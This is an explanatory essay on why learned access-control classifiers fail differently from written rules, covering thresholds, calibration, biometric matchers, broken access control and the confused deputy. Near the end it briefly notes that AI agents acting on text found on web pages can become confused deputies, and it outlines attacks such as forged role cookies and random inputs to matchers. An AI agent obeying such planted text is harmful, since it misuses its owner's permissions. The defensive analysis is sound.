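# Why learned classifiers fail differently from access-control rules

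## What separates an access rule from a learned classifier?

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what with which resource, such as who may read a file, open a door or send money from an account. The policy is the full set of decisions the system's owner has in mind, whether or not anybody has written it down correctly. A program must answer each request in agreement with that policy.

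For most of the history of computing, programs that control access to resources have followed access-control rules. Each rule is a written condition on who is asking, what they are asking for and in which circumstances, and it yields permit or deny. A learned classifier is instead a function fitted to labelled examples, which then assigns each new input to a class. Spam filters have sorted mail this way for decades, and researchers have more recently proposed using classifiers to control access to files and other resources.

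One request is enough to show how both work. Priya, an analyst in a company's finance department, asks to read the file payroll-march.

### The request under a written rule

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force, calls whoever or whatever makes a request the subject, and the thing it wants to reach the object. Priya is the subject here (strictly, the program running on her behalf is), the file is the object, and reading is the operation. Anderson arranges all permissions in a grid, the access matrix, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. For a very small company it might look like this:

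| | payroll-march | staff-handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Omar (head of finance) | read, write | read |
| Priya (finance) | read | read |
| Lena (marketing) | | read |

Most systems store each column of the grid with its object, as an access control list. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines such a list as the principals with authorized access to an object. A principal is the entity that holds permissions and is accountable for their use. When Priya's request arrives, the operating system looks up the list for payroll-march, finds her name with "read" beside it, and permits the request. It doesn't consider anything else about her, such as when she joined the company, what time she is asking, or where she is.

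Rules can take such things into account if somebody writes them in. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), who defined attribute-based access control for US federal agencies, describe rules that test attributes of the subject, the object, the operation and sometimes the environment. For example, one rule could let people read their own department's files during office hours. That rule would fill in thousands of cells of the matrix at once, including cells for employees the company has not hired yet. Its condition still has a definite answer, because the departments either match or they don't.

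If Lena asks for the payroll and no line on the list mentions her, a default-deny system refuses, because it refuses whatever no rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder call this principle "fail-safe defaults" and credit it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argue that it makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator leaves a line out of a list of permissions, the omission locks out someone with a right to enter, who complains, whereas a line missing from a list of prohibitions lets in an intruder, who keeps quiet. In a large system some objects will always get too little thought, and under default deny that neglect leads to refused access. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, adds the practical reason that a mixture of permits and denials, which Windows allows through explicit "deny" entries, is harder to interpret than permits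 alone.

Even a correct access list does not protect a file if a program can reach the file without consulting the list. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore ask for complete mediation, a check on every access to every object. The reference monitor carries out this check. Anderson requires that nobody can tamper with it, that every access goes through it, and that it is small enough for analysts to examine and test completely. If it were too large for that, nobody would have grounds for believing that it works correctly in all cases.

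Anderson's cautionary example is a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but suspended this check while the operating system's supervisor ran on the user's behalf. If the supervisor is counted as part of the monitor, the monitor and its supporting software come to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

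The reference monitor enforces whatever rules it is given, even bad ones. It also relies on a separate check that the person at the keyboard is Priya, since Anderson leaves identity checking outside the concept. Modern networks have also moved away from a single checkpoint. Smith judges complete mediation sensible but obsolete, because firewalls, spam filters and antivirus products now share the decisions and no one device has enough information to make them all.

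### The same request under a classifier

In *Toward Deep Learning Based Access Control*, Nobi, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) designed a system that would handle Priya's request without a list. The system learns from examples that each pair a user and a resource with the right answer. One record in their data consists of user 1011, resource 2021, eight numbers describing the user, eight describing the resource, and the digits 1 1 0 1, which mean that the user may perform the first, second and fourth of four operations.

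The descriptive numbers are the features. A real company would take them from data it already stores, such as joining dates or logs of past accesses, and no administrator would first have to work out which ones should matter. The digits at the end are the labels. Eight of the ten datasets are synthetic, and their labels follow from randomly generated rules. The other two come from Amazon, and the larger holds about 33,000 records of access that people there had allowed or denied by hand.

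Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until the outputs fit the labels. For each operation the network computes a score *p* between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the right answer is "grant". Writing *y* for the label (1 for grant, 0 for deny), the penalty on one example is

−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

If a request deserved a grant, the penalty is about 0.11 for a score of 0.9 and about 2.30 for a score of 0.1. Training lowers the average penalty over all the examples. Each example is only one of thousands that influence the weights, so the finished network may still get that example wrong. In an access list, by contrast, a single line determines the outcome. If Priya's line is deleted, the monitor refuses her next request.

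When the request for payroll-march comes in, the system looks up Priya's features and the file's, encodes them as zeros and ones, runs the network and takes its score for "read". It compares that score with a threshold, which Nobi and colleagues set at 0.5.

A much smaller classifier, with invented numbers, makes it easier to see what the threshold does. Let *s* be 1 if the user and the file belong to the same department and 0 otherwise, and let *r* be the number of finance files that the user opened last month. Suppose training produced

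*z* = −2 + 1.5*s* + 0.5*r*, with the score *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Priya works in finance and opened two finance files, so *z* is 0.5 and her score is 0.62. She gets in if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7, though nothing about her or the estimate has changed. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, part of the documentation for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, treats estimating a probability and deciding how to act on it as separate problems, like estimating the chance of rain and deciding whether to take an umbrella. It also warns that the library's default threshold of 0.5 is a poor choice for most uses. Doctors looking for tumours would want to act on a much lower probability, because missing a cancer is worse than doing a further test.

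For a payroll file, a false accept (granting a request the policy refuses) is probably worse than a false reject (refusing one it allows). Raising the classifier's threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. Calibration is a separate matter. In a calibrated classifier, about 62 of every 100 requests with a score of 0.62 should be granted.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the answer changes from one class to the other. With a threshold of 0.5, the boundary lies where *z* is zero, which means one finance file for somebody in finance and four for anybody else. Lena opened five finance files last month while preparing a campaign budget. She scores 0.62, the same as Priya, so the classifier lets her read the payroll. This result follows from the weights, though nobody decided that five finance files make up for being in the wrong department.

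The classifier also has no built-in equivalent of default deny. It computes a score for any input in the right format, including combinations of features unlike any in the training data.

Why trust its answers on new requests at all? The usual justification is that the training examples and the later requests come from the same source, much as a good opinion poll draws on the same people who will vote. Nobi and colleagues state the condition openly: networks predict well as long as the new sample matches the distribution of the training data. They hold back a fifth of each dataset for testing, which is normal practice, but a random split of one dataset more or less guarantees that the condition holds during the test. An access list needs no such assumption in order to return the answer its author wrote. (That answer can go stale, of course, if Priya moves to marketing and nobody edits the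 list.)

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs or labels in a classifier's training data and those it encounters in use. A merger that brings in a thousand employees with unfamiliar job titles would cause one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, similarly calls data "out-of-distribution" if they come from another time than the training data, and perhaps also from other surroundings or circumstances. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Brittleness, the broadest of these terms, means a large loss of correctness after a change that should matter little. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) divides the term into two claims, that a component works very well within some bounds and that it breaks readily outside them. Engineers were criticizing hand-written systems as brittle long before they said the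 same of neural networks.

### Specified and estimated conditions

Randomness explains little of the difference between an access rule and a learned classifier, because both are generally deterministic. A network's weights stay fixed after training, so the same input produces the same score. Language models that write text add randomness when they pick words, but an operator can switch that off.

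The one real exception is that computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives the example of (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, which comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Servers handle requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of addition. The same request can therefore get a slightly different score at a busy hour than at a quiet one, even though rerunning an identical batch gives an identical result.

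*Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) studies how varying only the server conditions affects the predictions of a fixed, trained text classifier. *Vosti* (2026) argues that a fix for language models has to cover the entire serving system, because the scheduler and the cache also affect what the arithmetic works on. Small numerical differences can flip a decision only when the score is already close to the threshold. Such flips are odd in a security control, but they are not the main reason classifiers make mistakes, since the small classifier would let Lena read the payroll every time if it were perfectly repeatable.

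The main difference between the two systems is that a person specified the rule, while a fitting procedure estimated the classifier's boundary from examples. If the company had trained on a different month's records, the weight on *s* might have been 1.2 instead of 1.5, and the boundary would have moved. Omar's decision to put Priya on the list would not have changed. A specified condition therefore differs from the policy when its author misunderstood the policy, misstated it or didn't update the condition when the policy changed. An estimated condition can differ from the policy even if nobody made a mistake, because a finite set of examples leaves the boundary uncertain.

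A written access rule can be an estimate rather than a specification. Organisations can "mine" rules by running an algorithm over access logs to produce rules that reproduce the logged decisions. Mined rules look like anything an administrator might have written, but *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) treats them as approximations, citing earlier work which found that no mining algorithm yields a completely accurate policy.

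People also call classifiers "fuzzy", which is fair in the loose sense that their scores are graded and their answers are least certain near the boundary. Fuzzy logic, however, is a calculus for statements that are true to a degree. "The room is warm" might be 0.7 true at 21 degrees, because warmth has no sharp cutoff and an engineer drew a curve to represent that. Priya's 0.62 instead expresses uncertainty about whether the policy allows her to read the payroll, which it either does or does not. A fuzzy-logic controller whose curves an engineer drew by hand belongs with the specified systems.

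Many real systems combine rules with learned classifiers. A person may write the rule "permit if the user is on the list and the login looks low-risk", but if a model supplies the risk rating, the rule inherits the model's errors. Sarghaleh and Hazrati raise this problem about the trust scores in some "zero trust" designs, where no request inherits authority from an earlier decision. They regard such a score as a graded, learned judgement and would keep it out of the part of the system that the security guarantees depend on. Even a plain list of names depends on a measurement if employees log in with a fingerprint.

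Access rules and language models can be combined in different ways. *BACGUARD* (2026), a defence against broken access control, reconstructs the facts of each request and applies deterministic logic to them, while a language model inspects the responses. *LLMAC* (2026) generates example scenarios from formal written policies and trains a language model on them to answer allow or deny. Although every condition in LLMAC began as a specification, the model applies a learned estimate of it, and editing the written policy does not change the model until someone retrains it. An engineer could protect the model from tampering and route every request through it, as Anderson requires of a reference monitor. But the model has about seven billion weights, and Anderson thought even a few hundred thousand instructions were too many to analyse.

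## What does a classifier's score say, and what does it leave out?

Priya and Lena both scored 0.62 for the payroll file, although the company wants only Priya to read it. Any threshold will either admit both or refuse both. Adding another feature, such as job title, might separate their scores.

The same thing happens on a larger scale whenever the classes overlap, meaning that some requests which deserve a refusal score as high as some which deserve a grant. Suppose that *z*, the raw score before its conversion to a probability, follows a bell curve for each class, with a standard deviation of 1. The curve for illegitimate requests centres on 0 and the curve for legitimate ones on 4.65, so they overlap only slightly. The normal distribution then gives these error rates:

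| Threshold on *z* | False accepts | False rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 0.04% |
| 2.33 | 1% | 1% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 17.5% |

The owner can eliminate false accepts by refusing everybody, or false rejects by admitting everybody, but no setting eliminates both. Lowering both at once requires moving the two curves further apart, with more informative features or a better model.

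### When illegitimate requests are rare

Error rates of 1% sound good. Suppose, though, that the company handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are illegitimate, and sets the threshold at 2.33. One illegitimate request gets through. The classifier stops the other 99, but it also refuses 1% of the 999,900 legitimate requests, which is 9,999. The share of refusals that are correct is therefore

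99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%.

A security team that investigated every refusal would find an innocent employee more than 99 times in 100. Overall accuracy does not show this. The classifier decides about 99% of requests correctly, while a program that granted every request would decide about 99.99% correctly.

Lowering the threshold to 1.28 would cut wrongful refusals to about 370 a day, and roughly one refusal in five would be correct, but ten illegitimate requests would get through instead of one. To keep false accepts at 1% and still have half of all refusals correct, the company would need a false reject rate of about 0.01%, a hundredth of its current rate.

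This arithmetic doesn't depend on machine learning. A written rule that wrongly refused 1% of legitimate requests would overwhelm the help desk just as badly. But an administrator could fix that rule by correcting its condition, while moving a classifier's threshold doesn't remove the overlap between the two curves.

Where should the threshold go, then? Let a false accept cost the company *A* and a false reject cost it *R*, and let *p* be the probability that a request deserves a grant. Granting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A* and refusing has an expected cost of *pR*, so granting is cheaper when

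*p* > *A* / (*A* + *R*).

If a false accept is 99 times as bad as a false reject, the threshold should be 0.99. This only works if *p* is a probability, and a neural network's output may not be one even if it lies between 0 and 1.

### Calibration

A classifier that decides between grant and deny is calibrated if, for every value of *p*,

P(the request deserves a grant | the score is *p*) = *p*.

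For classifiers with many classes, researchers usually check only the confidence, which is the probability the classifier assigns to its top answer. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, use the standard measure, expected calibration error. They sort *n* predictions into bins *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

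ECE = Σⱼ (|*B*ⱼ| / *n*) · |acc(*B*ⱼ) − conf(*B*ⱼ)|.

If all the answers fell into one bin, with an average confidence of 90% and 84% of them correct, the error would be 0.06.

The measure tends to understate the true miscalibration because of binning, according to earlier work cited in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026). Suppose half the answers in a bin have a confidence of 0.71 and are right 76% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.79 and are right 74% of the time. Both halves are off by 0.05, but in opposite directions, so the bin's measured error is zero.

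A perfectly calibrated classifier can also be useless. In the company with a million requests a day, a classifier that gave every request a score of 0.9999 would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish a thief's request from an accountant's.

A change in the mix of requests is enough to make a classifier's scores miscalibrated. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of legitimate and illegitimate requests, and it gives a request a score of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9 that the request is legitimate. In use, legitimate requests outnumber illegitimate ones by 9,999 to 1. If each kind of request looks the same as it did in training, the correct odds are 9,999 times higher, about 1,111 to 1, and the request is 99.9% likely to be legitimate.

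### Overconfident networks, and some underconfident ones

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of the time were systematically overconfident, and more so than older designs. The networks they examined included the ResNet and DenseNet families, which Nobi and colleagues later used for access control. Guo and colleagues proposed a simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a single number *T*, fitted on examples held back from training. With *T* = 2, Priya's *z* of 0.5 becomes 0.25 and her score falls from 0.62 to 0.56. She still gets in at a threshold of 0.5, but no longer at 0.6. Dividing every raw score by the same number keeps the requests in the same order, so in a two-class problem like this one, temperature scaling makes the scores more accurate as probabilities but doesn't separate the classes any better.

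Another fault of the small payroll classifier is that its *z* rises by 0.5 for every finance file the user opened last month, with no upper limit. Someone in marketing who opened 40 of them, perhaps to copy the archive before she leaves, has a *z* of 18 and a score of 0.99999998, even if nobody like her appeared in the training data. In 2019 Hein and colleagues proved something similar about networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its inputs into regions and applies a linear function in each. An input that moves far enough from the data in one direction ends up in a single region, where the raw scores change in proportion to distance, and in almost every direction the confidence approaches 100%.

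In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods of estimating uncertainty on increasingly corrupted images and other kinds of shifted data. Calibration generally got worse as the shift grew. Temperature scaling fitted on unshifted data helped little under a strong shift, and averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks performed best.

More recently, Hekler and colleagues compared three newer image classifiers with three older ones on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and found the newer ones *under*confident on familiar images. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of the images correctly, with a calibration error of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer classified 81.8% correctly but had a lower calibration error, 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016.

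On corrupted images the newer classifiers became less accurate, yet their calibration error fell. Hekler and colleagues explain that a shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which here partly cancelled the classifiers' initial underconfidence. Relying on two errors to offset each other doesn't seem very safe for a security control. Correcting the underconfidence in advance could also make calibration worse. For EVA, another of the newer models, temperature scaling gave a calibration error 0.018 and 0.034 higher than no correction under the two most severe levels of corruption.

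The newer classifiers' advantage also failed to carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues adapted two of the newer classifiers and two of the older ones to four kinds of medical image, then corrupted the pictures of skin lesions. Calibration error again grew with classification error, for both new and old designs. They attribute the newer classifiers' good calibration on ImageNet to training on vast amounts of similar data. A company with 30,000 access records is closer to the medical case, because it has far less data to train on.

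Even a miscalibrated score can help to pick out likely mistakes. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) compared plain confidence with a check that mildly alters each image in six ways, such as rotating or blurring it, and records whether the answer changes. They scored each method by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing). On clean images, plain confidence did better on average in every family of models. For one group of networks it led by 0.057, though the check used 8 to 15 times as much computation. The check did add information when noise or deliberate changes had made the confidence score unreliable, but its advantage under noise did not carry over to other kinds of shift.

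### Passwords and faces

A password check has no score at all. The system stores a scrambled form of the password, scrambles whatever the user types in the same way, and tests whether the two are equal. A legitimate user who types the right password gets in every time. An impostor has to know it, steal it or guess it, and a random guess at a random ten-character password of letters and digits succeeds about once in 8 × 10¹⁷ tries. (People choose much worse passwords than that, so real attackers guess common ones first.)

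A face-recognition system cannot test for equality, because two photographs of the same person are never identical. Instead, a network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a template, and the system compares two templates to produce a similarity score. It declares a match if the score reaches a threshold. In the presentation *Face Recognition* (2026), the NIST scientist Patrick Grother notes that the system's owner sets this threshold to implement a policy. A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score at or above the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it. When the system controls a door, a false match becomes a false accept and a false non-match becomes a false reject.

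Different products score similarity on different scales, so a score is informative only alongside the scores that comparisons between different people produce. Grother reports several algorithms' scores for two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An Idemia algorithm from 2024 returned 6803.72 and a Paravision algorithm from 2025 returned 0.4118. Both are strong matches, since fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people score that high. An NEC algorithm from 2014 returned 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score, but about one in 500 comparisons between different people reaches that score, and the match failed.

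NIST tests these algorithms continually. *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page by Neurotechnology, which competes in the tests, summarizes the results as of October 19, 2026. Each row below gives the false non-match rates of the best and median algorithms at a fixed false match rate.

| Photographs compared | False matches | False non-matches, best | False non-matches, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
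| Visa photo and border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Two border photos | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The best algorithms are very accurate on photographs that an officer took with some care. Kiosks take pictures unsupervised, often from above and with part of the face missing. On these pictures, the best algorithm fails to recognize about one traveller in 30, even though the test allows ten times as many false matches as the visa test. Accuracy also varies greatly between algorithms. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a trade-press report from March 2026, the algorithm ranked 112th on pairs of border photos had a false non-match rate of 1.08%, several times that of the leaders.

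A false match rate is an average over pairs of people, and some pairs are much more likely to match falsely than others. Grother reports results for one algorithm at a fixed threshold with a nominal false match rate of 3 in 100,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, the rate for pairs from the same part of the world ranged from about 1 in 24,000 to about 1 in 1,550, depending on the region. Many pairs from distant countries matched only about once in a million comparisons, which pulls the average down. An impostor who looks for a victim of similar age, sex and origin therefore has a much higher chance of matching than the nominal rate. Apple puts the rate for Face ID at about one in a million, but warns that it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. About 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins.

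The rarity of true matches also causes problems in face search. To show how powerful these searches have become, Grother searched for himself in a gallery that held his 2004 portrait and those of 12 million other people. If such a search amounted to 12 million separate comparisons, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, it would return about 12 strangers. Owners of search systems either raise the threshold far enough to avoid this or have the system return a ranked list for a person to review.

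### How much of the input space a matcher accepts

A false match rate measures how often a matcher wrongly accepts other people who present their faces. It doesn't cover an attacker who can bypass the camera and send data straight to the matcher, because that attacker doesn't have to present a face.

Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, explain the danger with a deliberately oversimplified example. A matcher measures one feature, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. All the user's samples fall below 0.5 and everyone else's fall above it, so training puts the boundary at 0.5. The matcher makes no errors on the test data, yet it accepts half of all random numbers between 0 and 1.

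This happens because the test measures errors only where people's data lie, while a random input can land anywhere. Zhao and colleagues use the term "acceptance region" for the set of inputs that a matcher accepts. With *n* features, each scaled from 0 to 1, all possible inputs fill an *n*-dimensional cube of volume 1, so the chance that a random input is accepted equals the volume of the acceptance region.

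Adding features shrinks the fraction of the feature space that a user's own data occupy, but not necessarily the fraction that the classifier accepts. If a user's samples span a tenth of the range of each of 50 features, they lie in a box that fills 10⁻⁵⁰ of the space. The classifier learns only a boundary between the user's samples and other people's, and a flat boundary through the middle of the space leaves half of it on the accepting side, however many features there are. Training doesn't penalize the classifier for accepting the empty regions, because they contain no examples of either kind.

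Zhao and colleagues rebuilt four published systems that recognize people by face, voice, walk or touchscreen swipes, and paired each with four types of classifier. For each of the 16 combinations they found the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where false accepts and false rejects are equally frequent. In nine combinations, the classifier accepted random inputs at a higher rate than its equal error rate. The worst system had an equal error rate of 3% and accepted 78% of random inputs, so an attacker would need fewer than two attempts on average. The attacker needs to know only the user's identifier, the number of features and the range of each.

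Sending random raw data, such as image pixels, was less effective because the system first extracts features from the data. The method still succeeded 12% of the time against one system with an equal error rate of 5%.

These results come from systems that train a separate classifier for each user. Many face-recognition products instead test how similar two templates are, as Grother describes, so the 78% figure shouldn't be assumed to apply to them. These products have related weaknesses, though. Grother reports that shrinking images to 32 by 24 pixels produces high similarity scores between different people, and he advises owners to keep anomalous inputs away from the network.

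Zhao and colleagues also found a fairly easy remedy for the large acceptance region, which error rates alone would not have revealed. They added artificial noise to the training data as examples of what to reject, which tightened the boundary around the user's real samples. The acceptance region shrank to almost nothing in six of the 16 combinations and fell below the false accept rate in 15, with little effect on accuracy for real people.

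### Neural networks that control access

*Toward Machine Learning Based Access Control*, a presentation by Krishnan, one of the designers of Nobi and colleagues' access-control network, gives an example in which a user called Alice asks for access to a project. Her scores for the four possible operations are 0.91, 0.79, 0.21 and 0.43. The usual threshold of 0.5 grants her the first two. Raising it to 0.8 would take away the second, and lowering it to 0.4 would add the fourth. Either change would also affect the permissions of an unknown number of other people. Changing an access list is slower, but the administrator knows whose access has changed.

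On most of their balanced datasets, which are synthetic, Nobi and colleagues' network had a false accept rate below 5% and granted more than 95% of the requests it should have granted. It compared well with rules that algorithms had mined from the same data. The mined rules made few false accepts, but one algorithm's rules granted at most a quarter of the requests they should have granted, and another's granted between 20% and 85%. Error rates of 5% would still be hard to tolerate in the company with a million requests a day, which would grant five illegitimate requests and refuse about 50,000 legitimate ones daily.

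The two Amazon datasets gave worse results. In the larger one, about 93% of the records are grants, and the network was biased towards granting, which raised its false accepts. In the smaller one, about 75% are denials, and the network wrongly denied many requests. The smaller dataset also contains users with identical attributes but different permissions. A classifier given only those attributes must assign such users the same score, as happened to Priya and Lena, so it will be wrong about one of them. An access list can give them different permissions because it identifies people by name.

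*Machine Learning in Access Control*, a survey of research up to the end of 2024, shows how hard it is to compare learned access-control systems. It reports an accuracy of 92.6% for one system on the larger Amazon dataset. If the test had the same proportion of grants as the full dataset, a program that granted every request would have been about as accurate. The system's AUROC of 0.975 is better evidence that it learned something, because it means that a request that should be granted nearly always scored higher than one that should be denied. Another study in the survey reached an accuracy of only about 50% on the Amazon data, which the survey attributes to sparse records.

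Nobi and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their approach, including that the network gives no reasons for its decisions. They tried to recover the reasons by estimating how strongly each feature influenced the outcome. To test the estimates, they took 4,581 requests that had been denied one operation and replaced the features one at a time, most influential first, with values from a request that should be granted. The first replacement turned about 5% of the denials into grants, and the second brought the total to about a third. Further replacements took it past half, but after the sixth it fell below 40%. Making a request more like an approved one can evidently count against it, which would be hard to explain to an employee.

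Like other learned systems, the network may also grant access it should refuse if somebody manipulates the information it receives.

Keeping the network up to date may be the most awkward problem in daily use. If Priya moves to marketing, engineers have to adjust weights that also determine everybody else's access, either by retraining the network from scratch or by fine-tuning it on the change. In tests that Krishnan describes, a network fine-tuned on new decisions began to get old ones wrong, and the researchers had to mix earlier examples back into the training. They also tried a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, but it failed to learn the changes accurately.

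## How do hand-written rules fail?

An access list can fall out of date. If nobody takes Priya off the payroll file's list when she moves to marketing, the system will apply the list correctly and still let her open the file.

A rule that tests attributes can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a rule lets people read their own department's files, and the personnel database still lists Priya under finance after she has left that department. The rule is right and the program evaluates it correctly, but the fact it depends on is out of date. Someone could also forge the fact. For example, a web application might store each user's role in a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with every request. If the server trusts the cookie, a user who changes "staff" to "administrator" gets an administrator's permissions.

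Sometimes the rule doesn't match the policy. Omar, the head of finance, wants only the people who prepare the payroll to read it. The database has no attribute for who prepares the payroll, so the administrator writes a rule that admits the whole finance department, including an intern who joined on Monday.

In other cases no rule applies. An outside auditor belongs to no department, so a default-deny system denies her access, while a system without default deny lets her read everything. Programmers face a similar choice when a check can't finish, for example because the personnel database is down. A program that "fails closed" refuses the request, and one that "fails open" grants it.

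A correct rule also can't block requests that bypass it. This is a failure of complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked. The company's internal website might hide the payroll link from marketing staff, while the server sends the file to anyone who types in its address. If Lena's own payslip is at an address ending in 1041, she can try 1042 to see someone else's. A nightly backup in an unprotected folder would also let people read the file without being checked.

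### Broken access control on the web

Mistakes like these are common. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), the latest edition of a list by a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks broken access control first, as the previous edition did in 2021. In data covering more than 2.8 million applications, an average of 3.73% of those tested had one or more of the category's 40 types of weakness. CPO Magazine, a trade publication, lists bypassed checks, failure to deny access by default and guessable identifiers as examples.

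Security misconfiguration rose from fifth place to second in OWASP's ranking. OWASP finds this unsurprising because applications' behaviour increasingly depends on their settings. The ranking also has a new category for mishandling exceptional conditions, which includes failing open.

The share of applications with at least one access-control weakness may be well above 3.73%. The previous edition, OWASP's *A01:2021* (2021), reported that 94% of applications had been tested for broken access control, with an average incidence of 3.81% and a maximum of 55.97%. The average therefore seems to combine many separate rates, some of them very high.

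Automated tests also miss some weaknesses. OWASP acknowledges that its data are largely limited to what the industry can test automatically, and it fills two of the ten places on its list from a survey of practitioners. Access control is hard to test automatically because a scanner can detect that the server sent Lena the payroll, but not whether the company wanted her to have it.

These percentages are not comparable with a classifier's error rate, because they are calculated per application, while a classifier's false accept rate is calculated per decision. An application with 4,000 instances of a weakness counts the same as one with four.

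### The confused deputy

A system can also give a wrong result even when each of its permissions looks reasonable. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes such a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler saved statistics there on which language features people used, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file in the directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user found out that the billing records were in (SYSX)BILL and gave the compiler that name. The user had no right to overwrite the billing records, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the request, so the debugging output replaced them.

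The compiler acted as a deputy for two parties, with one permission from Tymshare and another from the user. It was "confused" because the operating system gave it no way to specify which permission a request relied on.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a flaw in each. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output in other directories, but users had good reasons to put it there. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but some users might have legitimate access to files there, and the name SYSX didn't exist when the programmers wrote that code. It could refuse to write to the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The debugging code was correct until somebody gave the compiler a new permission for a different purpose.

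Tymshare's engineers added a way for a program to choose between its two permissions, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply one for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not supply one to the compiler, so the attack could not start.

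The problem has returned with AI agents. An agent that can read its owner's email and also acts on text it finds on other people's web pages is in much the same position as Tymshare's compiler. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by the software-security company Semgrep, predicts that agents on the web will create confused deputies at "superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the remedy.

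### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A flaw in the software underneath an access rule can make the rule irrelevant. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws known as PHP2Shell. According to OffSeq, a service that collects reports of software threats, the flaws let people run their own code on an affected server without logging in. An intruder who can do that can bypass the website's access rules and read any file the web server can read.

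An attack on a flaw like this gets past every rule in the application at once, whereas a classifier may accept only one forged request in twenty. The attack also works the same way on every affected server with the same version and settings, because those servers execute the same instructions. The emergency fixes covered versions 7.4 to 8.5.

A patch replaces the faulty instructions, so the attack stops working for everyone who tries it, and the website's owner doesn't have to change any access rules. But the patch only protects servers whose owners install it, and OffSeq reported that millions remained vulnerable after the release. Attempts to exploit the flaws had begun shortly before the patches were public, and attackers succeeded against real systems, including devices made by the security company Palo Alto Networks. Since a patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, owners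 also had to look for signs of earlier break-ins.

PHP still had at least one such flaw after the patch. The Hacker News' *PHP Warns of Another Unpatched RCE Risk* (2026) reported that two days later the project announced another way for an attacker to run code on a server. It affected only applications with an unusual configuration. PHP recommended switching off one feature until the next routine release rather than issuing a second emergency fix.

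Copies of a trained classifier can all fail in the same way, as copies of hand-written software do. If a company sells the same classifier to a thousand customers, an input that fools one copy will normally fool the others, because they all have the same weights. But the classifier has no faulty line of code for the vendor to replace.

### How "brittle" became a criticism

In the 1980s, critics called expert systems "brittle". These programs tried to reproduce a specialist's judgement with hundreds or thousands of hand-written if-then rules, usually collected by interviewing the specialist. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) used the word to mean that the programs were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually didn't detect their own limitations.

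McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. When doctors used it as intended, it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts on bacterial diseases. But if a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. McCarthy adds that a doctor would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea too.

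When given a bacterium missing from its rules, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, which researchers understood only after the program was finished, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". That is inconvenient but fairly safe, much like default deny. The cholera advice was more dangerous because the rules produced an answer, and nothing in it showed that they had left out the patient's most urgent problem.

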